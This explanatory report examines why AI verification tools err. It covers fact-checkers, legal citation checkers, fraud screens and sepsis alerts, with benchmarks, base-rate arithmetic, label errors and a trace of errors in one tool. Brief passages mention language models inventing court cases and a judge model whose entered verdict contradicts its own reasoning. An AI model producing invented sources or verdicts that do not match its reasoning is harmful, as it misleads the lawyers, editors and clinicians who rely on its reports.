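# Why automated decision-support systems remain fallible: errors in AI verification tools and the limits of confidence scores and evidence records

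## What an AI verification tool does and what it returns

A decision-support system is software that advises a person or an organisation on a decision but is not formally responsible for it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts systems ranging from simple rules and regression to generative AI in one category, provided they replace or assist an official's judgment. Its examples include software that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction and software that summarises a client's file for the officer deciding on eligibility.

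A verification tool is a decision-support system that checks a claim, a document or a case and returns a verdict such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The commercial fact-checking service Lenz takes a draft or a single claim, extracts the factual statements, searches for sources and returns one of five labels from "True" to "False". Lawyers use citation checkers because language models sometimes invent court cases. *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API* (Lissner, 2024) describes one from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit. The user sends up to about fifty pages of text, and the software extracts every citation, matches it against a database of court opinions and reports it as found, not found or ambiguous.

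Other tools check a case instead of a text. In its briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, describes software that analyses a patient's medical information for signs of stroke or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and alerts a clinician. In *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, nurses and doctors treat such alerts as a complement to their own work and hold the clinician responsible for the decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses software to screen requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a state benefit. According to the department's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the software calculates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them.

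### From a claim to a verdict

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical design of a fact-checking tool. One component retrieves evidence, and a second predicts whether that evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient to judge it. Working tools add other steps to these two. An invented example of a claim to check is "Brackwell Foods, founded in 1988, recalled its baby formula in March 2024 because inspectors found salmonella at its factory."

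Many tools begin by splitting the sentence into its three statements: Brackwell dates from 1988, it recalled formula in March 2024, and a salmonella finding was the cause. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that if a model scores the whole sentence at once, strong support for two parts can outweigh the evidence against the third. The same problem can return when the tool combines the results for each part. The system in *CREDENCE* gives the whole claim whichever label most of its parts received, so it would label the sentence supported if both details about Brackwell were correct and the accusation was false. A tool that refutes the whole claim whenever the evidence refutes one part would return the opposite verdict from the same findings.

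The next step is retrieval, the search for documents that bear on each statement. A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Another kind of search converts the query and passages into lists of numbers that represent meaning, so a query about salmonella can find a page about "bacterial contamination". Many tools run both and merge the rankings. A single round of searching may still miss necessary evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the made-up example of a claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The only content word the last passage shares with the claim is "France", so a tool may need to find the names Mira and Alder before it can search for that passage. Some tools therefore use a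 model to write a follow-up query based on the first results.

Retrieval usually returns more text than the next component can handle, so the tool selects some of it. The system in *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) splits a claim into three parts, fetches 50 documents for each part by keyword, and then has another model compare each document with the claim and reorder the list. Pavlíček and colleagues cap the final packet at eight passages and 16,000 characters. Anything outside the packet has no influence on the verdict, however relevant it is. Suppose the packet for Brackwell holds the company's own history page, the recall notice, a newspaper article from March that mentions suspected salmonella, and a food regulator's report from May. The report attributes the recall to soya that was not listed on the label and adds that every sample from the factory tested negative for salmonella.

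The judge is the model that reads this packet and chooses the verdict. In Pavlíček and colleagues' design, it fills in a structured form with the verdict, a stance (for or against the claim) and a confidence for each passage, the passages it cites, the share of the claim that the evidence covers, and a prose justification. For Brackwell, the judge marks the regulator's report as refuting the claim, marks the newspaper article as neutral because it reports only a suspicion, and returns the verdict "refuted".

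That answer may not be the one the user receives. Before releasing it, many tools run validation, a set of fixed rules that ordinary program code applies to the judge's reply. Pavlíček and colleagues use four:

- A "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage that the judge itself marked as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A "supported" verdict needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
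- If passages point in opposite directions, the verdict has to be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
- If the claim reports what someone said or wrote, a second call to the model checks whether the cited passages establish the speaker, the statement and its date.

The tool changes any verdict that breaks a rule to "not enough information". If the newspaper article had been marked as supporting the salmonella story, the judge's correct verdict of "refuted" would have broken the third rule. The user would have seen the same label as if the search had found nothing.

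Validation rules differ from tool to tool. The system in *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) checks promises companies made when they first sold shares to the public. In its benchmark version, every quotation from the judge must match the source word for word, except for spacing. This rule catches invented quotations but cannot establish that a genuine quotation supports the verdict. For legal citations, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) sets out a fixed order in which the tool first checks that the case exists and the name matches, then checks the quotations and the holdings (what the court decided). If the case does not exist, everything attached to it fails too.

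### What the user sees

For the Brackwell claim, a typical results page might contain the following.

| Part of the output | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Refuted |
| Confidence score | 0.87 |
| Findings by statement | Founded in 1988: supported. Recall in March 2024: supported. Salmonella as the cause: refuted. |
| Sources | Food regulator's report, May 2024; recall notice, March 2024; company history page |
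| Quoted passage | "Every sample from the factory tested negative for salmonella." |
| Reasoning | The recall took place, but the regulator attributes it to soya missing from the label. |

The confidence score is a number that indicates how likely the tool's verdict is to be right. Calibration is the agreement between these scores and the observed share of correct verdicts. If the tool is well calibrated, verdicts scored 0.87 are right about 87 times in 100. The last three rows belong to the evidence record, which is everything the tool keeps to justify its verdict: sources, quoted passages, written reasoning and search logs, which are often hidden from the user.

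Real products vary on all of this, and a number in the result may not be a confidence score. Lenz prints a score from 1 to 10 after its longer check, but the scores from the models on its review panel grade the claim, not the models' confidence in that grade. When no public record settles a claim, Lenz returns "No Public Record" and no score. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a citation checker that shows valid citations in green, with a confidence level, and invalid ones in red.

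The same word can also stand for different amounts of checking. Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* surveys citation checkers for lawyers and lists some that only confirm that a case is real and others that also look for misquotations and misstated holdings. A result of "valid" from the first kind gives much less assurance.

The DWP employee sees no risk rating on the referral and no sign that a model produced it. The department also mixes in requests from a control group, which it describes as a safeguard against human bias. Withholding the rating also reduces the opportunity for automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other information contradicts it.

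### Statistical risk models and language-model tools

The DWP's software is a supervised classifier, an older kind of system than the tool that checked Brackwell. Its developers trained it on past requests for advances and their outcomes to learn which characteristics of a claim went with fraud. Hospital alerts often work in a similar way. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes one called TREWS, which uses a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose results the software combines) to identify from electronic records which patients are at risk of sepsis.

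A model of this kind takes a fixed list of inputs and returns a probability for one question that its developers chose in advance. Somebody has to choose the cutoff above which the probability becomes a verdict. If an agency sets the cutoff at 0.7, a request at 0.69 and a request at 0.02 both pass as "not high risk". The output includes no quotations from documents and no written reasons. An unchanged model normally returns the same number for the same inputs.

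A language-model tool can take almost any claim that a person can put into words, including claims unlike anything in its developers' tests. It retrieves documents and writes a justification that the user can read and dispute. This matters to the FDA, which asks whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation from some clinical software, including tools built on language models. But the tool's flexibility also means that more steps can go wrong, the confidence score may be just more text that the model generated, and the same question can produce different verdicts.

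Still, the two families have much in common for the user. Both turn uncertain evidence into a short label, and both depend on records that other people made, including any gaps in them. A fraud model trained on past investigations reflects the investigators' choices about whom to investigate, much as a fact-checker is limited by the gaps in its archive.

### Five faults and two directions of error

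A verdict can go wrong in five ways, and Brackwell supplies an example of each.

- **Incorrect:** the label does not match the facts. The tool returns "supported" for the statement that salmonella caused the recall.
- **Incomplete:** the tool leaves part of the claim, or evidence that matters to it, out of account. It confirms the founding year and the recall and returns nothing on the cause.
- **Biased:** errors fall more heavily on some people, languages or viewpoints than on others. The tool wrongly confirms accusations against firms that publish in Polish more often than against firms that publish in English.
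- **Outdated:** the verdict was right at an earlier date and no longer is. The tool reports that the formula is off the shelves, although shops began selling it again in June.
- **Unstable:** the same tool returns different verdicts on the same input. It answers "refuted" on Monday and "not enough information" on Tuesday.

A careful reader with the right documents could discover that a single verdict is incorrect, incomplete or outdated. Bias and instability are harder to catch because they show up only when someone compares many cases or asks the same question again. The faults also overlap, since an outdated verdict is incorrect today and an incomplete search is a common cause of wrong labels.

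A tool's verdict is wrong if it reports something that is absent (a false positive) or misses something that is present (a false negative). What counts as "positive" depends on what the tool is looking for: fraud for a fraud screen, sepsis for a sepsis alert, or a bad citation for a citation checker. LawNext found that a citation checker marked real cases as invalid, which are false positives, because the brief abbreviated a party's name or gave only a Westlaw number (a commercial database's own reference) that the tool could not match. For the unmatched numbers, the checker showed the same message as for cases the reviewer had made up. An invented case marked valid in green would have been a false negative.

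"Not enough information" fits neither description, since the tool has given no verdict. But it can do the same damage as a false negative if the user takes it to mean that nothing is wrong.

### High-stakes settings

Which error is worse depends on who bears the consequences. A false alarm about sepsis takes some of a clinician's time, while a missed case can kill the patient. Frequent false alarms also do harm, because staff stop heeding them. A setting is high-stakes when errors cause serious harm or loss, are hard to reverse, and affect someone other than the person using the tool.

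Legal and administrative definitions use similar criteria. The EU AI Act's *Article 7* sets out what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use of AI to the law's list of high-risk uses. The criteria include the extent of the possible harm, whether the people affected can realistically opt out, how much less power they have than the organisation using the system, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Under the article, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire for federal departments, sorts automated decisions into four impact levels, based partly on the decision's duration and reversibility.

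The harm a wrong verdict can do depends on how people use it. A journalist who runs the Brackwell claim through a checker before telephoning the company loses little if the verdict is wrong, because the company can answer. If a supermarket chain cancels contracts because of the same verdict, the loss falls on Brackwell and its workers, who never saw the results page. Benefit screening lies between these cases. A claimant whom the DWP wrongly refuses may go without money until the first regular payment, while the official who refused loses nothing. The claimant can, however, appeal or make another request.

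Anyone who has to act on a verdict in such a setting can check it first, for example by testing the tool on cases with known answers or by opening the sources it cites. Each check removes only some of the doubt, so it matters what uncertainty remains. A tool with an excellent test record may still be wrong about Brackwell, and a quotation that does appear in the regulator's report may not settle what caused the recall.

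## Testing the tool on cases with known answers

The most direct way to learn how often a tool is wrong is to test it on cases with known answers and count the mistakes. Developers often publish results like these, but they come from the developers' own test cases. A newsroom or hospital needs to know how the tool performs on the cases it will handle there.

### Setting up the test

The test cases should come from the work the tool will do. A newsroom could draw 300 claims at random from those its reporters sent for checking over the past few months. Recent claims are better than old ones because the published answers to old ones may be in a language model's training data.

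Published test collections, called benchmarks, tend to be tidier than real work. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gathered examples from 14 benchmarks, then removed about 42% because a model judged the statement ambiguous or impossible to verify on its own. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", with no clue to what "this" was. Reporters will still paste unclear sentences like that into a checker.

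Each case then needs a reference label, the answer that the test treats as correct. People should settle it before they see the tool's verdict, which might otherwise sway them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe how they labeled JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven language models, and split the answers into single claims. Three professional annotators judged every claim as of a stated date, since the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. All three used the same web pages, up to ten per claim, from sites that the researchers had approved in advance. The researchers excluded two fact-checking sites because their articles might give the verdict away.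 The work cost about $7.50 a claim, so a newsroom's 300 claims would cost roughly $2,250.

The test should also give the tool the same kind of input it will receive in use. Niwa and colleagues gave six models a claim together with the passage that decides it, then repeated the test with the original question and the whole answer added. The two commercial models' results changed little, but the four smaller open models did much worse. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of claims "supported" in the first test and 93% in the second, although it was told to judge only the one claim. If users will paste whole drafts into a checker, testing it on isolated sentences could greatly overstate its accuracy.

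### Two kinds of error and the base rate

Suppose the newsroom sends 10,000 claims through a tool and 1,000 of them are false, a base rate of 10%. The tool gives the right verdict on 90% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones.

| | Tool flags as false | Tool passes as true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| True claims | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 |

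The tool flags 1,800 claims as false, and half of those flags are wrong. It passes 8,200 claims as true, of which 100, or about 1.2%, are false. An editor can therefore rely on its "true" verdicts much more than its "false" ones.

Three terms describe the table. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of false claims that the tool catches. Specificity is the share of true claims that it passes. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. With a base rate *b*, a sensitivity *s* and a specificity *c*:

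precision = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*))

If half of the newsroom's claims were false, the same tool's precision would be 90%. If only 1% were false, it would be about 8%, because the tool would raise 990 wrong flags and only 90 right ones. Benchmark results can mislead readers because benchmarks often contain a far higher share of false claims than real work does. Seo and colleagues, for example, balanced their examples one to one. A user can put the sensitivity and specificity from such a test into the formula with the local base rate, as long as the claims in both places are about equally hard to judge.

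Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these separate figures. The newsroom's tool is 90% accurate, but so is a program that calls every claim true, and that program misses all 1,000 false ones. The test should also count how many true and how many false claims ended as "not enough information", because leaving them out would make a tool that avoids hard cases look better than it is.

A tool that makes no errors in a test may still make them in use. If its real error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly drawn cases produce no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 300 cases without an error are still compatible with an error rate of about 1%. The rule applies to each kind of error separately. If only 30 of the 300 claims are false and the tool catches them all, it could still miss almost one false claim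 in ten. The newsroom can reduce this uncertainty by collecting extra false claims from the same source and using them only to measure sensitivity.

### How far benchmark scores carry over

Researchers often report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every label equal weight. They first calculate an F1 for each label from its precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores across the labels. The newsroom's tool has an F1 of 0.64 for "false" and 0.94 for "true", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.79. The program that calls everything true has the same accuracy as the newsroom's tool, but its F1 is 0.95 for "true" and 0 for "false", so its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

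In August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues used this measure, among others, to compare nine systems on four datasets. SciFact contains biomedical claims written by experts. ClimateCheck contains climate claims from social media, which systems check against about 394,000 scientific abstracts. ClimateFEVER pairs climate claims with Wikipedia, and AVeriTeC pairs claims from fact-checking websites with evidence from the open web. Two of the systems, AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, had come first and second in a 2025 competition based on AVeriTeC.

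SANCTUARY had the best macro-F1 on SciFact, 0.70. On ClimateCheck it scored 0.31, slightly below the 0.33 for labels chosen at random. Longformer, a language model that the researchers trained on ClimateCheck claims and gave no evidence, had the top score there, 0.61. A simple statistical method that uses only the words in a claim reached 0.59. Both methods had an advantage over SANCTUARY because they were trained on the same dataset. But buyers usually apply a tool to material it was not developed on, as the researchers did with SANCTUARY here.

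A program can score well on fact-checking without looking at any evidence if the wording of the claims is a clue to their labels, as it appears to be in ClimateCheck. A high score on such a dataset may come from recognising a style of writing, so anyone testing a tool should try a crude method on the same cases to see how much better the tool does.

The ranking of the two competition systems also depended on the measure. On AVeriTeC, AIC CTU led by 0.54 to 0.22 on the competition's score, which compares a system's evidence with the annotators', but SANCTUARY led on plain accuracy, by 71% to 61%. Someone who needs sources to quote might therefore choose a different system from someone who needs only the label.

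Usmanova and colleagues then replaced the evidence from the search with passages that human annotators had chosen. The accuracy of two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 percentage points, which suggests that retrieval is a large source of error. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, also did worse with retrieved evidence. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, it was right on 87% with the annotators' evidence and on 38% with evidence from a keyword search. With no evidence it was right on 81%, possibly because its training data included some of the published fact-checks. A tool's accuracy when it is given the right passages is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy when it has to find them.

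Averages can also hide which claims a tool gets wrong. In JSFactCheckBench, annotators marked a claim as "main" if it directly answered the question. If the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, a claim that it is free would be main, and a claim that the hospital may charge for treatment would be supplementary. Only a quarter of the claims were main claims. All six models were less accurate on these than on supplementary claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points, although the gap was statistically significant for only three models. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, but its accuracy on main claims was only 67.0%. Three models with almost the same overall accuracy did better on main claims.

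The two groups had nearly the same mix of labels, so the mix does not explain the gap. Perhaps main claims are harder because the questions came from rumours and the direct answer is the disputed part. A tool that gets only the cause of the Brackwell recall wrong is right on two statements out of three but useless to the supermarket. Testers should mark the statement the decision depends on and report errors on it separately.

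### Errors in the reference labels

All of these scores depend on the reference labels being right, and quite often they are wrong. Seo and colleagues had four language models judge 1,749 benchmark examples. They set aside 344 in which a model's answer differed from the label and three automated reviewers found no fault with its reasoning. Five of the researchers then read these cases, with two reading each one. They found that the label was wrong in 117 cases and that 159 were ambiguous, together about 16% of the full set. The model was wrong in only the remaining 68.

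Many of the ambiguous cases depend on small differences between the document and the claim. In one, the figure is 1000.3 in the document and 1000 in the claim. In another, a news report mentions "United" and the claim mentions the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United that some readers don't know. At first, the two researchers reading a case agreed only 52.4% of the time.

When Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases, the macro-F1 of nine models rose by between 8 and 13 points. The ranking also changed, and MiniCheck, a small model built for fact verification, fell from second place to fifth. The 16% is still a rough figure, because the researchers read the model's reasoning before they decided, and a fluent argument may have persuaded some of them. They also did not inspect cases in which all four models agreed with the label, so they would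 have missed any mistake that the models and the label shared.

Other re-checks give very different results. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts re-examined 30 claims on which an automated checker and the benchmark disagreed. Without knowing which answer came from which source, they sided with the checker on 28. In *VISTA* (2025), new annotators disagreed with the original labels on 26.4% of the dialogue turns they read. But people who object to a label can be wrong too. In *M4FC* (2025), paid annotators flagged many labels as incorrect, but when the researchers checked the whole test set themselves, they found that only 0.7% were.

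Some sets of labels make disagreement likely. AVeriTeC has a fourth label for "conflicting evidence" or "cherry-picking". Usmanova and colleagues point out that this label combines two separate judgements, whether the sources contradict each other and whether the speaker chose only the convenient facts. Annotators find it hard to apply such a label consistently. *M4FC* reports human agreement of 0.74 on verdicts in AVerImaTeC, a separate dataset of claims that combine text and images. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

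Usmanova and colleagues also had two language models review 40 apparent errors from their four datasets. Both models attributed 38% of them to a wrong or debatable label. The sample is small and the models' judgments agreed only moderately, but the researchers sensibly caution that a difference of less than about five points between two tools may just be noise in the labels.

A newsroom with 300 claims can do better than a simple vote among its annotators. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which discusses medical text, explains that a dissenting annotator may have missed something, entered the wrong value or interpreted the case differently. Its remedy is adjudication, in which further reviewers examine the disputed cases and, for factual questions, search for evidence. These reviewers need to be free to look beyond the original evidence. When Niwa and colleagues had two new annotators relabel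 50 claims, the new labels matched the originals on 94%, but the new annotators had received the passage behind the original judgement. They could catch a misreading of it but would probably not have noticed that a better source existed.

A fair review re-checks the cases in which the tool and the label disagree, along with a random sample of those in which they agree. Re-checking the disagreements alone can only raise the tool's score, because every corrected label turns an apparent error into a success.

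### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model is an example of a tool whose developer's test was repeated by a customer. Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, and its model uses the records to score each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

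In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 stays in their own hospital and obtained 0.63. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists a specificity of 83% for the same test and a sensitivity of 33%, which means the model missed two cases in three. About 6.6% of the stays involved sepsis, and combining that rate with the sensitivity and specificity in the precision formula gives the same 12%.

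Much of the gap came from the reference labels. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official American ones and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently.

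Michigan's result was not unusual. Patel and colleagues pooled results from eleven sites and got 0.65. The best site reached 0.72, which is below the bottom of Epic's range. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic's figure was more accurate for its deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die. Outside studies of that index averaged 0.79, against Epic's 0.80.

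In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it prospectively on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and it outperformed the first version at every site. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

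Most alerts from the new version are still false. Wong and colleagues set the cutoff at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The base rate explains part of the difference between sites. The model flagged 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct (20% against 26%), because only 1.8% of its patients in the analysis had sepsis, against 6.4% in Oregon. The cutoff ranged from a score of 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have had far more alerts or missed far more cases.

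The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without an available blood count, because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model was also already in use, so its alerts may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so some alerts may have been counted as correct partly because of the orders they prompted, although sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived.

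A silent trial avoids this problem. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 198,494 visits to hospitals around Boston and stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. They compared the same scores with three established definitions of sepsis. The share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9% and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94, depending only on the definition. A hospital comparing two vendors' figures would need to know which definition each used.

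## Finding the step where a wrong or incomplete verdict arises

A test on known cases shows how often a tool is wrong but not why. Suppose a tool checks whether salmonella caused the Brackwell recall and returns "not enough information" when the right verdict is "refuted". The search may have missed the regulator's report. The judge may have received the report but decided that it did not settle the matter. Or the judge may have answered "refuted", and a validation rule then changed the verdict.

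Each fault needs a different repair. If the search missed the report, the tool needs a better search or a larger collection, and a better judge would probably not help. If the judge misread the report, more searching won't help, and the developer has to change the model or its instructions. If a rule overturned a correct verdict, someone has to rewrite the rule. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which examines errors that remain after a web search, also lists a kind of error in the test itself, where the scoring program rejects an answer that means nearly the same as the reference answer.

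To tell these faults apart, a developer needs to save each claim's packet, the judge's verdict before validation, and the final verdict. A buyer who cannot see inside the tool can run a rougher test by resubmitting the claims it got wrong with the decisive passage attached. If the verdict is then correct, the error probably came from the search, as it often did when Usmanova and colleagues made a similar swap.

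### Following the evidence through one tool

In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues at the University of Ostrava published a study that traced 293 claims through their tool in this way. One hundred came from FEVER, a dataset of claims based on Wikipedia, and 93 came from FEVER 2.0, a set of claims that people wrote to be difficult for checking systems. The other hundred were real-world claims from AVeriTeC. The judge was a small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters.

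The researchers checked every claim under two conditions. In the first, the tool searched a small store that held only passages the annotators had used as evidence. The store had 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and between one and ten for each AVeriTeC claim. The search could hardly miss the evidence in such small stores, so any remaining errors had to come mostly from later steps. In the second condition, the tool searched the full collections, which held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, almost 73,000 archived web documents.

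With the small stores, a single search retrieved the complete annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The tool still gave a wrong verdict on 56 claims with complete evidence in the packet. Its most common mistake was to return "not enough information" when the reference label was "supported" or "refuted". It did this 34 times, and in 33 of those cases the packet contained all the evidence. The judge abstained in 15 of the 33, and validation rules overrode its verdict in the other 18.

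One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day, the American holiday, is incapable of honouring the contributions workers have made to the country's prosperity. The error arose as follows:

1. The search found the annotated sentence, which says that the holiday honours exactly those contributions.
2. The judge marked the sentence as refuting the claim, and its written reasoning reached the same conclusion.
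3. In the field for the verdict, the judge nevertheless entered "supported".
4. No passage supported that verdict, so a validation rule changed it to "not enough information".

A test of the search alone would count this claim as a success, and a test of the final verdict would count it as a failure. Neither would show that the judge had marked the passages correctly but entered the wrong verdict. The rule kept a false "supported" from reaching the user, but it could only make the tool abstain. The same contradiction occurred in five of the 18 cases, and in all five, the judge's marks on the passages would have given the right verdict.

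The most damaging rule, for claims that report what someone said, blocked ten verdicts, seven of them correct. The tool applied it whenever a claim contained a word from a list of reporting verbs, so it also applied it to some claims that don't report what anyone said, such as "35% of revenue goes to states", where it mistook "states" for a verb. On the AVeriTeC claims, validation as a whole reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65, one fewer than a program would get by always answering "refuted".

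The judge's own 15 abstentions look more like the result of a stricter standard of proof than the annotators used. For example, the judge did not accept a passage describing a film as science fiction as evidence that the film was not horror. In four cases, the evidence traced a story to a satirical or fabricated news site, and the judge treated this as insufficient to show whether the event had happened. The annotators had accepted such inferences. A newsroom would probably want the tool to accept them too, while a court might not, so the fix is to tell the judge which inferences are allowed. These explanations are tentative because a language model proposed the categories and no human checked them independently. The split between 15 and 18, however, comes directly from the saved replies.

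With the full collections, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. On the 228 claims with annotated evidence, the causes of the errors also changed.

| Where the tool lost the claim | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
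| Evidence found, but left out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
| Complete evidence in the packet, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Tool failed to finish | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. The small AVeriTeC stores held the annotators' own answers, some of which state the conclusion outright, while the full collections held the text of web pages. For the full collections, the researchers also counted the evidence as complete if the packet had any passage from each page the annotators cited, so some of the 20 errors in the fourth row may be search failures.

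The larger collections also caused a different kind of mistake, in which the tool gave definite verdicts on claims whose correct label was "not enough information". Of 65 such Wikipedia claims, it got 49 right with the small stores and only 14 with the full ones. Most of the correct answers with the small stores were easy, because those stores held nothing on the subject of 39 of the claims. The full stores covered all of Wikipedia and held plenty of related text, which the judge usually treated as enough for a definite verdict. The researchers did not check whether some of those verdicts were justified.

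Extra searching did not recover the loss. In one method, the model could run another search after reading the first results. In a second, it planned up to three questions before searching. These methods changed accuracy by between −2 and +3 points compared with a single search. In a third, the model acted as an agent and chose its own searches, using eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. The agent scored 4 points higher than the single search on FEVER, 5 lower on FEVER 2.0 and 6 higher on AVeriTeC, but these differences could be due to chance. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points lower. The agent searched more, but its final packets contained the complete evidence less often. In a rerun designed to reduce random variation, the first method gained 1 to 4 points but used more than twice as many model calls.

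All of these search results come from one small model, and a stronger one might plan its searches better. The researchers had also used the 293 claims while developing the tool, so its accuracy on new claims may differ. In a side test, they gave the same packets to ten judges from eight model families. The judges returned "not enough information" on 17 to 82 of the 215 claims that had a definite label, and the 9-billion-parameter model did so least often. Because nobody had checked that these packets held complete evidence, some of the abstentions may have been right.

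*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same group, addresses part of that problem. The researchers gave several judges the annotators' evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages about other claims. The 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 claims, and a judge from the same family three times its size was right on 156. The larger judges abstained far more often and were no more accurate when they decided. A larger model is therefore not a reliable fix for a tool that abstains too much. When the researchers removed the annotated evidence, the systems still gave definite verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have been correct answers from memory, but the evidence they were given did not support them.

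### Checking a claim or looking up the answer

In the Ostrava results, many errors occurred after the search. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that models mainly lack the right information and reason well enough once they have it.

One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had already rated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "not enough information". Without web search, the standard models had a macro-F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Models built to reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score from 0.26 to 0.76, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell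 from 0.32 to 0.27. Gemini gave a web address in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, which suggests that it hardly used search.

The researchers then built a store of about 24,500 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the six that most resembled the claim. The macro-F1 of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 0.27 to 0.90. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* presents that as the best result, although GPT-4o with both web search and the summaries reached 0.92.

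These figures do not show that the models can check claims, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The store included a summary of the article about each test claim, and in 98% of cases that summary was among the six that the model received. The model therefore mostly had to recognise the matching summary and copy its label. To measure checking, the researchers would have had to remove the verdicts from the summaries or use claims that PolitiFact had not yet rated.

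Look-up is still useful because newsrooms often encounter rumours that someone has already investigated, but it can also fail. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the test, scored only 0.38 with six summaries, even though they nearly always included the answer. When the matching summary was missing, the models did poorly at giving the correct response, "not enough information".

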